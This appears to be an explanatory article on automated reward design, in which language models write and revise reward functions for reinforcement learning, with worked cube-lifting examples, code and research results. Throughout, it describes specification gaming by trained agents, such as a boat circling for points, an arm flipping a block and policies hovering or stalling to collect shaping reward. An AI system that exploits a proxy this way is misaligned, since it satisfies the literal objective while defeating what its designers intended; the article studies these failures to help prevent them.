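# Language models that propose their own reward terms: how automated reward design works and how it can be gamed

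## Reward functions, proxies and the reward design problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a program called the reward function gives it a number at each step, and a training algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. For decades people wrote reward functions by hand, mostly through repeated guessing, training and correcting. Since 2023, when a system called Eureka made the approach well known, researchers have given much of this work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model writes the reward function as computer code, receives a report on what the trained system did, and writes a new version, often without human input between versions.

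Training reinforces whatever behavior the reward function scores highly, which can differ from what the designer intended. This is the main difficulty in reward design, and it predates language models.

### Policy, reward and return

Take a robot arm that must reach a cube, lift it and hold it up for two seconds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward design methods, uses much the same task to fix its terms. Many times a second the arm's controller reads the angles of the joints and the position of the cube, then sends commands to the motors. The rule that turns readings into commands is the policy, nowadays usually a neural network. At every step the reward function takes in the state of the arm and the cube and returns a number. One attempt, from start to finish, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later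 rewards usually counting for a little less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is typically just below 1. At γ = 0.98, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 13% as much as an immediate one.

Training runs the policy for many episodes, with some randomness in its actions, and shifts the network towards the actions that led to high returns. The algorithm itself makes no reference to the cube or to holding it. If the designer also wants the arm not to slam the cube into the table, but the reward function leaves that out, nothing in training will discourage slamming.

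### Why designers add terms

The obvious reward for the arm is 1 when it completes a two-second hold and 0 otherwise. This reward is accurate but very sparse, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random and will almost never grasp a cube by accident, let alone keep hold of it. Nearly every episode therefore returns zero, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

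In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) tested how well agents (learning systems) learn when the reward depends only on success. In their simplest test, the agent flipped one bit of a string at a time until the string matched a target, with a penalty of 1 on every step before the match. A standard algorithm solved this only for strings of up to 13 bits. At 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, and a learner may never see any reward except the penalty. A standard algorithm also failed to teach a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, or pick up a box and place it when the reward again depended only on success.

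Their own remedy was to replay each failed attempt as if the place where the object ended up had been the goal all along, and with it the arm solved all three tasks almost perfectly. So a success-only reward is not hopeless. But the trick suits tasks where many different outcomes could each count as a goal, and the more common remedy is to pay for progress along the way. For the cube, that gives something like:

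R = w₁R_reach + w₂R_lift + w₃R_hold

Each R with a subscript is a reward term. R_reach rewards having the gripper near the cube, R_lift rewards the cube's height, and R_hold rewards keeping it up. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts relative to the others. *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) describes how people usually arrive at such a formula, a process some researchers call "graduate student descent". They start with something simple, train a policy and watch it, then add a term or change a weight and retrain, repeating this until the behaviour looks acceptable.

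Every added term is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. An arm usually gets near the cube before lifting it, but it can also stay near the cube without lifting it. Suppose that an episode lasts at most 200 steps and ends early on success, that R_reach gives 1 per step while the gripper is close, and that a completed hold earns a bonus of 50. Ignoring discounting and the other terms, an arm that arrives at step 20 and finishes the hold at step 80 earns 60 + 50 = 110. If it instead hovers until time runs out, it earns 180 without attempting the difficult grasp. The best policy hovers for most of the episode and completes the hold at the last possible moment, for 230. Raising the bonus does not fix this, because stalling before finishing always earns more than finishing promptly.

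One known fix is to reward changes in closeness instead of closeness itself, so that the arm gains reward by approaching and loses the same amount by retreating. Carefully built terms of this type, called potential-based, leave the best policy unchanged but do not guarantee that the arm learns anything. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried simple rewards based on the distance between object and target, but neither the standard algorithm nor their own method learned any of the three tasks. They suggest that this was because the shaped reward differed greatly from the condition for success, and because it penalised moving the box the wrong way. The penalty discouraged exploration, and some of their arms learned not to touch the box at all.

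### The boat that did not finish the race

A well-known failure of a hand-written reward comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the company's researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track.

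Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, who define the term this way in *Specification gaming* (2020), gathered about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and the designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without lifting the block.

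Krakovna and colleagues argue that small errors in the reward matter more as training algorithms improve, because a strong algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a weak one would miss. For example, a poor algorithm might never learn to stall until the last second, as the hovering arm did.

### The reward design problem

If the best reward to train on need not be a direct statement of the goal, choosing it becomes an optimisation problem of its own. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the problem its general form. In the notation of more recent work it reads:

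R* = the R that maximises E[F(A(R))]

A is the whole training procedure, which takes a reward function R and produces a trained policy. F, which many papers call fitness, scores that policy. E is the average over everything random, including the starting positions, the randomness in training and the environments the policy may encounter. In the original version, F scores the agent's entire history, including the time it spends learning. For the cube, F could be the share of test attempts that end in a two-second hold. Eight successes in ten attempts would give F = 0.8, regardless of the policy's total reward under R.

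Singh and colleagues used a toy world to show that an agent can score higher on F when its reward R differs from F. They put an artificial animal on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. F counted the steps on which the animal was not hungry, and drinking added nothing to it. But the animal could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. Rewarding the animal only for not being hungry worked very badly. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst, although thirst does not appear in F. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some rewards made relief from thirst so valuable that the animal stayed well watered but did not eat often enough.

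The same reward term can help or harm, depending on its weight. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis attribute the benefit to the learner's limits. In their experiments, a simulated bird hunts for worms at the ends of corridors. If the bird can plan only a few moves ahead, a reward for eating gives it no guidance until a worm is close. A different reward can compensate for this limited planning.

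The intended objective, the selection score and the reward are distinct. The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down. The selection score, F, ranks candidate rewards by the policies they produce. The reward, R, is what the policy receives during training. The formula links R to F but does not include the intended objective. In *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), for example, the evaluation metric stays fixed while the search varies the reward. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a person can supply F or an automatic procedure can determine it.

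F is usually nearer to the intended objective than any reward term, but it can easily be a proxy too. An arm that jerks violently while it holds the cube gets the same 0.8 as one that holds it still. Faust and colleagues saw something similar with a simulated humanoid that had to get up off the floor. They tried selecting for two different metrics, and neither produced what most people would call standing up. When they selected for the benchmark's standard score, the humanoid jumped and fell in a loop, and when they selected for height, it rose steadily to just above kneeling.

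*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers more recent evidence that points the same way, though from a small study. Of 67 policies trained through automated reward design on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers rated recordings of the policies and judged all 9 unnatural. The researchers then wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reward. The benchmark's reward was therefore at least partly at fault, not only quirks of training.

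A better automated search over R improves only F. If OpenAI had searched for the best boat-racing reward with the game's points as F, the search would have ranked the lagoon policy above every policy that finished the course. With finishing time as F, it would have rejected the lagoon policy.

### From exhaustive search to the present loop

Researchers automated the search for R before language models could write code. Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively, training an agent under every candidate, up to 54,000 in their second experiment, which is practical only in tiny worlds. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small reward programs instead, and on the hunger-and-thirst task the result beat the best reward from the exhaustive search. Sorg and colleagues used a gradient method, which estimated how a small change in each number in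 the reward would affect the designer's return and adjusted the reward while the agent was still running. This requires access to the way the agent plans. Faust and colleagues kept the terms people had already written and tuned only the weights, training up to 1,000 agents per task. On their hardest task, making a humanoid travel far, this beat tuning the learning algorithm's own settings by 489% with one of the two algorithms they tried. Evolving whole programs took many trials, while the methods that needed less computation required a person to specify the form of the reward first.

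A language model can start from a description of the task in plain words and draw on what it has learned about programming. The systems built on this idea mostly share one loop, here with the cube as the task:

1. Propose. The language model, or proposer, receives the task description and information about the simulator, often its source code. It writes several candidate rewards, usually as short Python functions. If the simulator came with a reward of its own, the researchers withhold it.
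2. Check. Software discards candidates that crash. Some systems also test a candidate on recordings from earlier rounds and reject it if it ranks dropped cubes above held ones.
3. Train. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains at least one policy on each surviving candidate. This is the inner loop, and it takes most of the computing time.
4. Judge. Something scores the resulting behaviour: the benchmark's own success test, a person, or a vision-language model, which is a model that takes in images together with text.
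5. Revise. The system keeps the best candidate, or a handful, and passes the results back to the proposer. If the cube reaches the right height but drops at once, the proposer might raise the weight on R_hold. Steps 1 to 5 together form the outer loop.

A search with five rounds, ten candidates per round and a million simulator steps per candidate uses 50 million steps, and many of them can be wasted. *Beyond Scripted Search* counted 684 candidate rewards from a tree-search version of the loop, across seven tasks with simulated robot hands. Of these, 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in any later prompt to the proposer.

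## How a language model writes reward terms

The first step of the loop turns a request such as "lift the cube and hold it up for two seconds" into a program that returns a number at every time step. In 2023 researchers tried three ways of using a language model for this: having it score behaviour itself, fill in the numbers of a ready-made reward, or write the reward's code from scratch. Most current systems have the model write code, though some have brought back part of the ready-made structure.

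### Direct scoring, templates and free code

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 as the reward function. The prompt contained a description of the task, the user's objective, a text account of what the agent had done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program converted the answer into 1 or 0, and the agent trained on that number. One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer. The agent had to learn to reject offers that a particular user would find unfair, such as anything under 30% of the total. GPT-3 scored offers accurately when given a single example with a short explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by 32% on average.

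Direct scoring suits objectives that are hard to put in a formula, like being a "versatile" negotiator, but it takes a lot of computation. A robot that needs a reward at each of a million steps would need a million calls to the model. Even in their one-step games, Kwon and colleagues collected GPT-3's answers in batches and reused them to save queries. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls querying a model at every step computationally prohibitive. Models still score behaviour in current systems, but usually as the judge in step 4, after training.

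Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, called the model only when a user gave an instruction. People had written the reward terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose among them and set their targets and weights:

R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ(s, a, ψᵢ))

Here, s is the state and a is the action. Each rᵢ measures the gap between the robot's situation and a target ψᵢ, for example between a box's current height and 0.5 metres. The function nᵢ turns the gap into a penalty that is zero at the target, and wᵢ is the penalty's weight. To lift a box, GPT-4 could call one function that rewards bringing the robot's palm close to the box and another that sets the box's target height. The prompt forbade it from inventing its own functions.

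In Yu and colleagues' system, GPT-4 wrote the reward in two stages. It first described the motion in words by filling in a form, then translated the description into function calls. A planner, not reinforcement learning, then searched for actions that scored well. When the researchers removed the first stage and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often included a reward for the drawer being open but left out one for moving the hand to the handle. The full system handled about 90% of 17 simulated tasks, against 50% for a system that assembled behaviour from ready-made skills. Yu and colleagues name the fixed list of reward terms as a limitation. It made the system more stable but ruled out rewards that change during a task.

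*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) dropped the list and let GPT-4 write the whole reward function. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, GPT-4's rewards trained policies about as well as rewards that experts had written and tuned, or better. To test whether the extra freedom mattered, the researchers took the experts' rewards for six tasks and removed every if-else statement, leaving a plain sum of terms. The stripped rewards did about as well as GPT-4's on the three simpler tasks, including lifting a cube, but failed on the three harder ones. A reward for a long task seems to need some way to start rewarding the next step once the previous one is done.

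### What the model receives and returns

For the model to write usable code, the prompt must include the names of the simulator's variables. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 a condensed outline of the environment as Python classes. In this outline, the robot has a gripper position and joint velocities, the cube has a position, and a function checks whether the gripper holds an object. In the prompt, they also listed the usual components of a manipulation reward, described the task in a sentence or two, and specified the first line of the function. When they added a worked example from another task, GPT-4 was more likely to divide the reward into clear stages.

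Current systems do more preparation before writing any code. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) first expands the user's request into a specification that lists the relevant physical signals and the failures to expect. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then writes the reward from this specification and from details such as joint names and body structure. In MLREF, built by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash first analyses the task, including ways an agent might appear to make progress without finishing. It lists the simulator's variables with their types and shapes, and specifies four to six terms, each with a name, inputs and a purpose. It then writes each term as a separate function. The final reward is a weighted sum, much as in the 2023 template, but here the model writes the terms itself and can put conditions inside them.

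In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol runs as an agent that can read the simulator's source code, look through records of earlier runs and test a reward in short training runs before submitting it. It returns 1 to 12 named terms, which the system adds to the task's own reward.

The wording of the prompt can also affect which behaviours the model considers. MLREF's prompt includes an instruction not to assume that behaviour must be smooth, stable or human-like, and the sentence "Success may arise from aggressive, unstable, or surprising interactions." This is sensible if the benchmark's success test captures everything the designer wants. But it makes the model less likely to write a term for gentle handling, which is a problem if the designer also wants the arm not to slam the cube into the table.

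### A reward for the cube

Here is an invented reward in the style of these systems. It assumes 20 steps per second, so a two-second hold lasts 40 steps. It also assumes that the simulator empties `memory` before each episode.

```python
# Runs once per simulator step
def reward(state, memory):
    # Distance in metres from the gripper to the cube
    distance = np.linalg.norm(state.gripper_pos - state.cube_pos)
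    # How far the cube has risen from where it started
    height = state.cube_pos[2] - state.cube_start_height
    # R_reach: near 1 at the cube, near 0 far away
    reach = 1 - np.tanh(5 * distance)
    # R_lift: rises from 0 to 1 over 20 cm, only while gripped
    lift = np.clip(height / 0.2, 0, 1) if state.grasped else 0.0
    # Is the cube gripped and high enough on this step?
    is_up = state.grasped and height >= 0.2
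    # Count steps in a row; go back to zero if the cube drops
    memory["held"] = memory.get("held", 0) + 1 if is_up else 0
    # R_hold: rises from 0 to 1 over the two seconds
    hold = min(memory["held"] / 40, 1.0)
    # Multiply each term by its weight and add them up
    total = 0.2 * reach + 0.5 * lift + 1.0 * hold
    # Return the total, and the separate terms for the log
    return total, {"reach": reach, "lift": lift, "hold": hold}
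```

Much of the design is in small choices. With the factor of 5, `reach` is 0.24 at a distance of 20 cm and 0.90 at 2 cm, so the arm earns more reward as it gets closer to the cube. With a factor of 50, `reach` would be practically zero at 20 cm and give no guidance. If `lift` did not require a grip, the arm could earn reward by knocking the cube into the air. Even with these choices, `reach` still rewards the arm for hovering near the cube.

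### Checks before training

Models make ordinary programming mistakes. Xie and colleagues inspected 100 functions that GPT-4 had written without a worked example or any chance to correct them, and 87 ran properly. Of the other 13, 6 used one object's attribute on another, 3 used an attribute the model had invented, and the rest had faulty syntax, mismatched array shapes or a wrong library call. Running the code and sending error messages back to the model cut the error rate from about 10% to near zero.

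Most systems now do something similar before spending computing time on training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) runs each function on dummy inputs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with only a few basic operations such as `abs` and `min`. If the function crashes, the model gets the error message and up to three more tries. Urgun and Gungor also require that the same input always gives the same output and that values are finite and not too large. During training, they also limit the sum of the added terms, to between −8 and 8 per step in the cooking game Overcooked.

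These checks catch broken code, but a reward can pass all of them and still train the wrong behaviour. In *Text2Reward*, GPT-4 wrote a reward function for stacking one cube on another and letting go. The code ran without errors, but the trained arm placed the cube correctly and then kept hold of it. The function gave at most 3 per step for holding the cube in place and 5 per step for a cube released and at rest. The arm would therefore have earned more by letting go, but it had not learned to do so in training. A person who watched the recording had to point out the failure.

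### How first drafts fail

Wang and colleagues argue that this kind of reward writing is closer to debugging than to one-shot generation. They worked mainly with MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In its DoorKey-8×8 task, an agent that sees only part of the grid at a time must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the rewards, trained agents for 3,000 episodes, and repeated each condition with ten random seeds (settings that fix the randomness of a run).

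Two kinds of failure recurred in the first drafts. In reward flooding, a small bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly adds up until it outweighs the reward for finishing. One draft gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. The other failure was misreading the interface. Some drafts used fields that did not exist or got the action numbers wrong (in MiniGrid, for instance, action 0 means "turn left"). Wang and colleagues also saw a few rewards that were too weak to guide the agent, but found these hard to tell apart from ordinary training failures.

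The remedy starts with a trial run of 500 episodes. If the agent succeeds less than 95% of the time, software applies simple rules to the results. Mainly, it warns of flooding when the mean shaped reward per episode is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. It also warns of weak shaping when both are below 0.1. The model then receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a list of common failures, and writes a new version. After at most three rewrites, a new agent trains on the final reward.

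In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the first draft gave bonuses for picking up the key and opening the door, but also 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Its trial agent succeeded 29% of the time. The success rate rose to 67% and then 78% over the next two versions. The last version dropped the per-step bonus and penalised standing still for too long, and the fully trained agent reached 99%.

The average success rates on five of the nine grid tasks were:

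| Task | No added reward | First draft | After rewriting | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The gains on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor are large. But on LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no added reward, and rewriting the reward terms recovered only part of the performance lost with the first draft.

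Rewriting a reward function helps most when the drafts differ a lot in quality, and may not help much if most of the variation in results comes from something else. When the researchers trained ten agents on one DoorKey-8×8 reward, the agents' success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With ten different drafts and a fixed training seed, the standard deviation was 47.5 points. The researchers then trained agents on every combination of five drafts and five seeds. The choice of draft accounted for an estimated 96% of the variance on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval 66% to 100%) and 50% on KeyCorridor (0% to 90%). On Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot learns to hop, the estimate was 7%, also with a wide interval.

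### What the gains depend on

Extra training does not explain the improvement. Agents trained without the added reward reached only 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor, even with as many episodes as the full procedure used, including its trials. It is harder to tell which part of the feedback helped.

Wang and colleagues first removed both the warnings and the list of common failures, leaving the model with its code, the success rate, the mean reward and a request to do better. Success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. They then restored the list, which is the same for every draft, but not the specific warnings. Success rose to 87.6% and 70.7%, so the list recovered about two thirds of the drop on DoorKey-8×8 and four fifths on KeyCorridor. The remaining gap could be chance. On DoorKey-8×8, almost all of it comes from a single seed, on which the list-only version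 scored 1% and the full version 100%.

If a fixed list does most of the work, it could go into the very first prompt. In a stricter comparison the researchers did this, and added a complete description of the interface. Rewriting then started from these better-informed drafts:

| Model | DoorKey-8×8, draft → rewritten | KeyCorridor, draft → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
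| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With the full description, none of the functions that passed validation used an undocumented field or an invalid action, so better documentation largely prevented these errors.

Rewriting may still help, since five of the six averages went up and ten seeds are few for results this noisy. On KeyCorridor, Opus 5 improved on four seeds and tied on the other six. Even if rewriting had no effect, four differences would all go the same way one time in eight, so the test could not have come out significant. But the experiment gives little reason to think that diagnosing each draft adds much once the first prompt is good.

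Other ways of using the same budget also did well. Writing three independent drafts and keeping the best gave 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. A very small evolutionary search, using Haiku and the better-informed prompt, averaged 98.4% on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7% on KeyCorridor. Diagnosis averaged 94.6% and 46.5%, though both differences could again be due to chance.

The KeyCorridor result also looks fragile. In smaller reruns of the standard procedure, with at most five seeds each, average success on KeyCorridor ranged from 35% to 71%, below the main result of 86.7%. Similar reruns on DoorKey-8×8 always averaged at least 93%. In one three-seed test, switching off the flooding warning raised KeyCorridor success from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that false alarms had led the model to rewrite working rewards, although it is hard to be sure with so few seeds.

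The flooding rule can also fail. It would catch an arm that hovers near the cube for the whole episode, because success would be near zero, but it would miss one that hovers until the last moment and then completes the hold, because that arm succeeds every time.

The rule failed on locomotion tasks. Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, have no success test, so the software recorded a success rate of zero while mean rewards were around 2,000. Every trial therefore triggered the flooding warning, and the model kept removing terms that had been working. On Hopper, agents trained this way averaged a return of 525, compared with 882 for agents trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's standard reward. The researchers then replaced the rule with one that checks whether returns rise or fall during the trial. This stopped the false warnings, but the rewritten rewards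 still did no better than the first drafts on either robot.

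## How proposed terms and weights become one reward

A model-written reward can contain a dozen terms, but the training algorithm takes only one number per step. The last line of the code usually combines the terms into that number. This line sets the trade-offs that a policy can exploit, so combining the terms poorly can produce a bad reward even when each term is sensible on its own.

### Sums, products and gates

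The usual choice is a weighted sum, as in the cube reward:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Most automated methods keep the weighted-sum form from the first draft to the last. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that extra rounds bring diminishing returns because later rounds mainly tune the weights. Fixed weighted sums are also typical when developers train language models to be helpful, harmless and concise at once, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). A weighted sum also combines the scores when a model sets weights for scientific objectives, as in the discovery system SAGA, or for the items of a grading rubric.

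When reward terms are added together, a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. Suppose one term rewards a firm grip and another rewards gentle movement, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A robot arm that grips firmly but moves roughly might score 0.9 and 0.1, while an arm that is middling at both scores 0.5 and 0.5, so both arms get a total of 1.

| Rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
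| Sum, both weights 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two arms have the same sum, but the balanced one has a higher product and a higher minimum. Multiplying a factor by a weight doesn't change how a product ranks policies, because doubling one factor doubles the result for every policy. To make a factor count for more, the designer has to raise it to a power.

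The drawback of multiplying terms is that a single zero makes the whole reward zero. If the cube reward were reach × lift × hold, an untrained arm would receive no reward until it had lifted the cube, so the reward would be nearly as sparse as a success-only one.

Multiplying terms does not prevent gaming either. A policy must then achieve some of every term, but each term is still a proxy. HumanoidBench's own reward for walking multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed towards 1 metre per second and low motor effort. The policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned their high scores under rewards of this kind.

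Designers also use thresholds, caps and gates. A threshold pays nothing until a quantity passes some level, and a cap stops the payment from growing beyond another. The cube reward in the previous section has both, since `hold` counts only steps with the cube at least 20 cm up and stops rising after 40 of them. A gate lets one term count only while some other condition holds:

R = w₁r_reach + w₂·g·r_lift

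Here g is 1 while the arm grips the cube and 0 otherwise. This puts a product inside a sum, as the `lift` term in the cube reward already does. The arm still gets guidance from r_reach before it grips anything. Similarly, a reward can give a simulated humanoid credit for pushing a box only while both its hands touch the box. A gate depends on how the simulator measures the condition. If `grasped` is true whenever two fingers touch the cube, the arm may learn to pinch a corner.

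### Why written weights can mislead

A weight multiplies a term's values, so its effect depends on the term's units. Suppose that closeness to the cube runs from 0 to 1 and that motor effort, which is penalised, is about 400 per step in the simulator's units. If both terms have a weight of 1, the penalty is about 400 times the highest closeness reward, and the arm does best by barely moving. Similarly, measuring a distance in millimetres instead of metres would multiply that term's influence by a thousand, even with the same weight.

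A term's influence depends on how much its total differs between the behaviours the policy could choose, not just on its size. If every episode lasts 200 steps, a term that gives 5 on every step, whatever the arm does, adds 1,000 to each episode and doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward. But if the episode ends on success, the same term rewards the arm for delaying.

A common remedy is to rescale every term to the range 0 to 1 before applying the weights. This makes the weights easier to read but doesn't account for how often each term can add reward. A closeness term can add reward on all 200 steps, while a success bonus adds it only once, so rescaled terms can still cause reward flooding.

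### How small a weight can make hovering pay

The hovering arm in the first section earned a generous reward for closeness. A much smaller one can cause the same problem. Suppose again that an episode lasts 200 steps. Hovering near the cube pays w per step, and for simplicity the arm earns this from the first step. Completing the task at step 60 pays 10 and ends the episode. Without discounting, the totals are:

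- Finishing at step 60: 60w + 10
- Hovering to the end: 200w

Hovering earns more than finishing when 140w is greater than 10, or when w is above about 0.071. At w = 0.1, finishing earns 16 and hovering earns 20, even though the bonus is a hundred times the payment per step.

At w = 0.05, finishing earns 13 and hovering earns 10, but finishing is the better choice only for an arm that can already do the task. Suppose a failed grasp at step 60 knocks the cube out of reach, so the arm earns nothing more. If a grasp succeeds with probability p, trying it earns 3 + 10p on average, which is more than the 10 from hovering only when p is above 0.7. Early in training, p will be far below 0.7, so the arm may settle into hovering before it gets good enough for finishing to earn more.

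An arm that can do the task may still gain by stalling first, as in the first section. Discounting counters this by shrinking a late bonus. With γ = 0.98 and w = 0.1, finishing at step 60 is worth about 6.5 and hovering about 4.9. Finishing sooner is always better when w is below about 0.2 at this discount factor, or below about 0.01 at γ = 0.999. The same reward code can therefore favour finishing promptly or stalling, depending on the discount factor, which is usually not in that code.

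### Potential-based shaping

The first section mentioned potential-based shaping as a fix for hovering. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. For the cube, Φ could be the gripper's closeness. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds this to the ordinary reward:

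F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1, the arm receives the change in closeness at each step, so it earns nothing by staying in place. If closeness goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then up to 0.9, then down to 0.4, the arm receives +0.3, +0.4 and −0.5. These add up to 0.2, which is the final closeness minus the initial closeness.

With discounting, the sum over an episode of T steps collapses in the same way:

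[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the code sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the same policy remains best.

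In the hovering example, suppose Φ is w times closeness. Without discounting, finishing now earns 10 − Φ(s₀) and hovering earns −Φ(s₀), so finishing earns 10 more for any w. The reset at the end is necessary because the return would otherwise depend on where the arm stopped.

Wiewiora (2011) also explains why this is harmless. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the return each action will bring. Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that uses the potential to set its initial estimates. The shaping acts as a first guess, which experience can correct.

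*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any kind of change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer would need to know more about the environment to rule this out.

Model-written terms usually fall outside the guarantee. The `reach` term in the cube reward rewards the arm for being close, not for getting closer. Potential-based shaping would also require the previous state, the discount factor and a reset at the end of the episode, but the function receives only the current state. Human practice is similar. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, points out that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping without the guarantee. A language model that learned from published robot code has probably seen far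 more direct shaping than potential-based shaping.

If all the guiding terms were potential-based, a bad weight could slow learning but could not make hovering optimal, because a weighted sum of potentials is itself a potential. But some terms are meant to change the best policy. A penalty for slamming the cube into the table is useless if the best policy still slams it. Such terms belong in the ordinary reward, where their weights can change which policy is best. Potential-based terms also preserve whatever behaviour the ordinary reward favours, including circling the lagoon if that reward is the points in a boat race.

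*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared model-written rewards from four automated methods, including Eureka, with the benchmarks' own hand-written rewards. It used a distance that ignores potential-based differences. A distance of 0 means that two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten robot-arm tasks, three methods averaged about 0.2 and the fourth about 0.3. On four simpler control tasks, the figures were between 0.3 and 0.45.

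The model-written rewards resembled the hand-written ones but were not just potential-shaped versions of them. Five rounds of revision generally did not bring the two closer. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the distance between them fell significantly in 1 and rose in 10. This is not necessarily bad, since the benchmarks' rewards are proxies too, and the distance had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies scored.

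### Means treated as ends

The hovering arm earns reward for a step towards the goal as if that step were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies this mistake in general. It distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want for what they lead to.

The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where each step gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always keep moving.

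If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that keeps moving averages 0.97 per step. To guide the agent, the designer might replace the penalty of 1 per step in the intermediate state with a reward of 5. Under this proxy, an agent that keeps moving averages 1.03 per step and one that stays in the intermediate state averages 5. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the lowest possible. Any intermediate reward above about 1 has the same effect, even though 1 is only a hundredth of the reward at the goal.

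Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy r̂ as a mixture, up to rescaling and adding a constant:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

Here r is the true reward, and V* is the value of a state, meaning how much better than average the agent can expect to do from there if it acts optimally. The number β sets how much the proxy conflates the two. The researchers prove that for any fixed β above zero, the best policy under the proxy is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

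The proof covers only this three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble when the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often but can easily keep returning to promising states that give little reward themselves. The cube task fits this description reasonably well. Completion ends the episode, so the arm can collect the bonus only once, but it can be near the cube on every step. The fit is inexact because the theorem concerns an average over unlimited time, and hovering near the cube has no penalty of its own.

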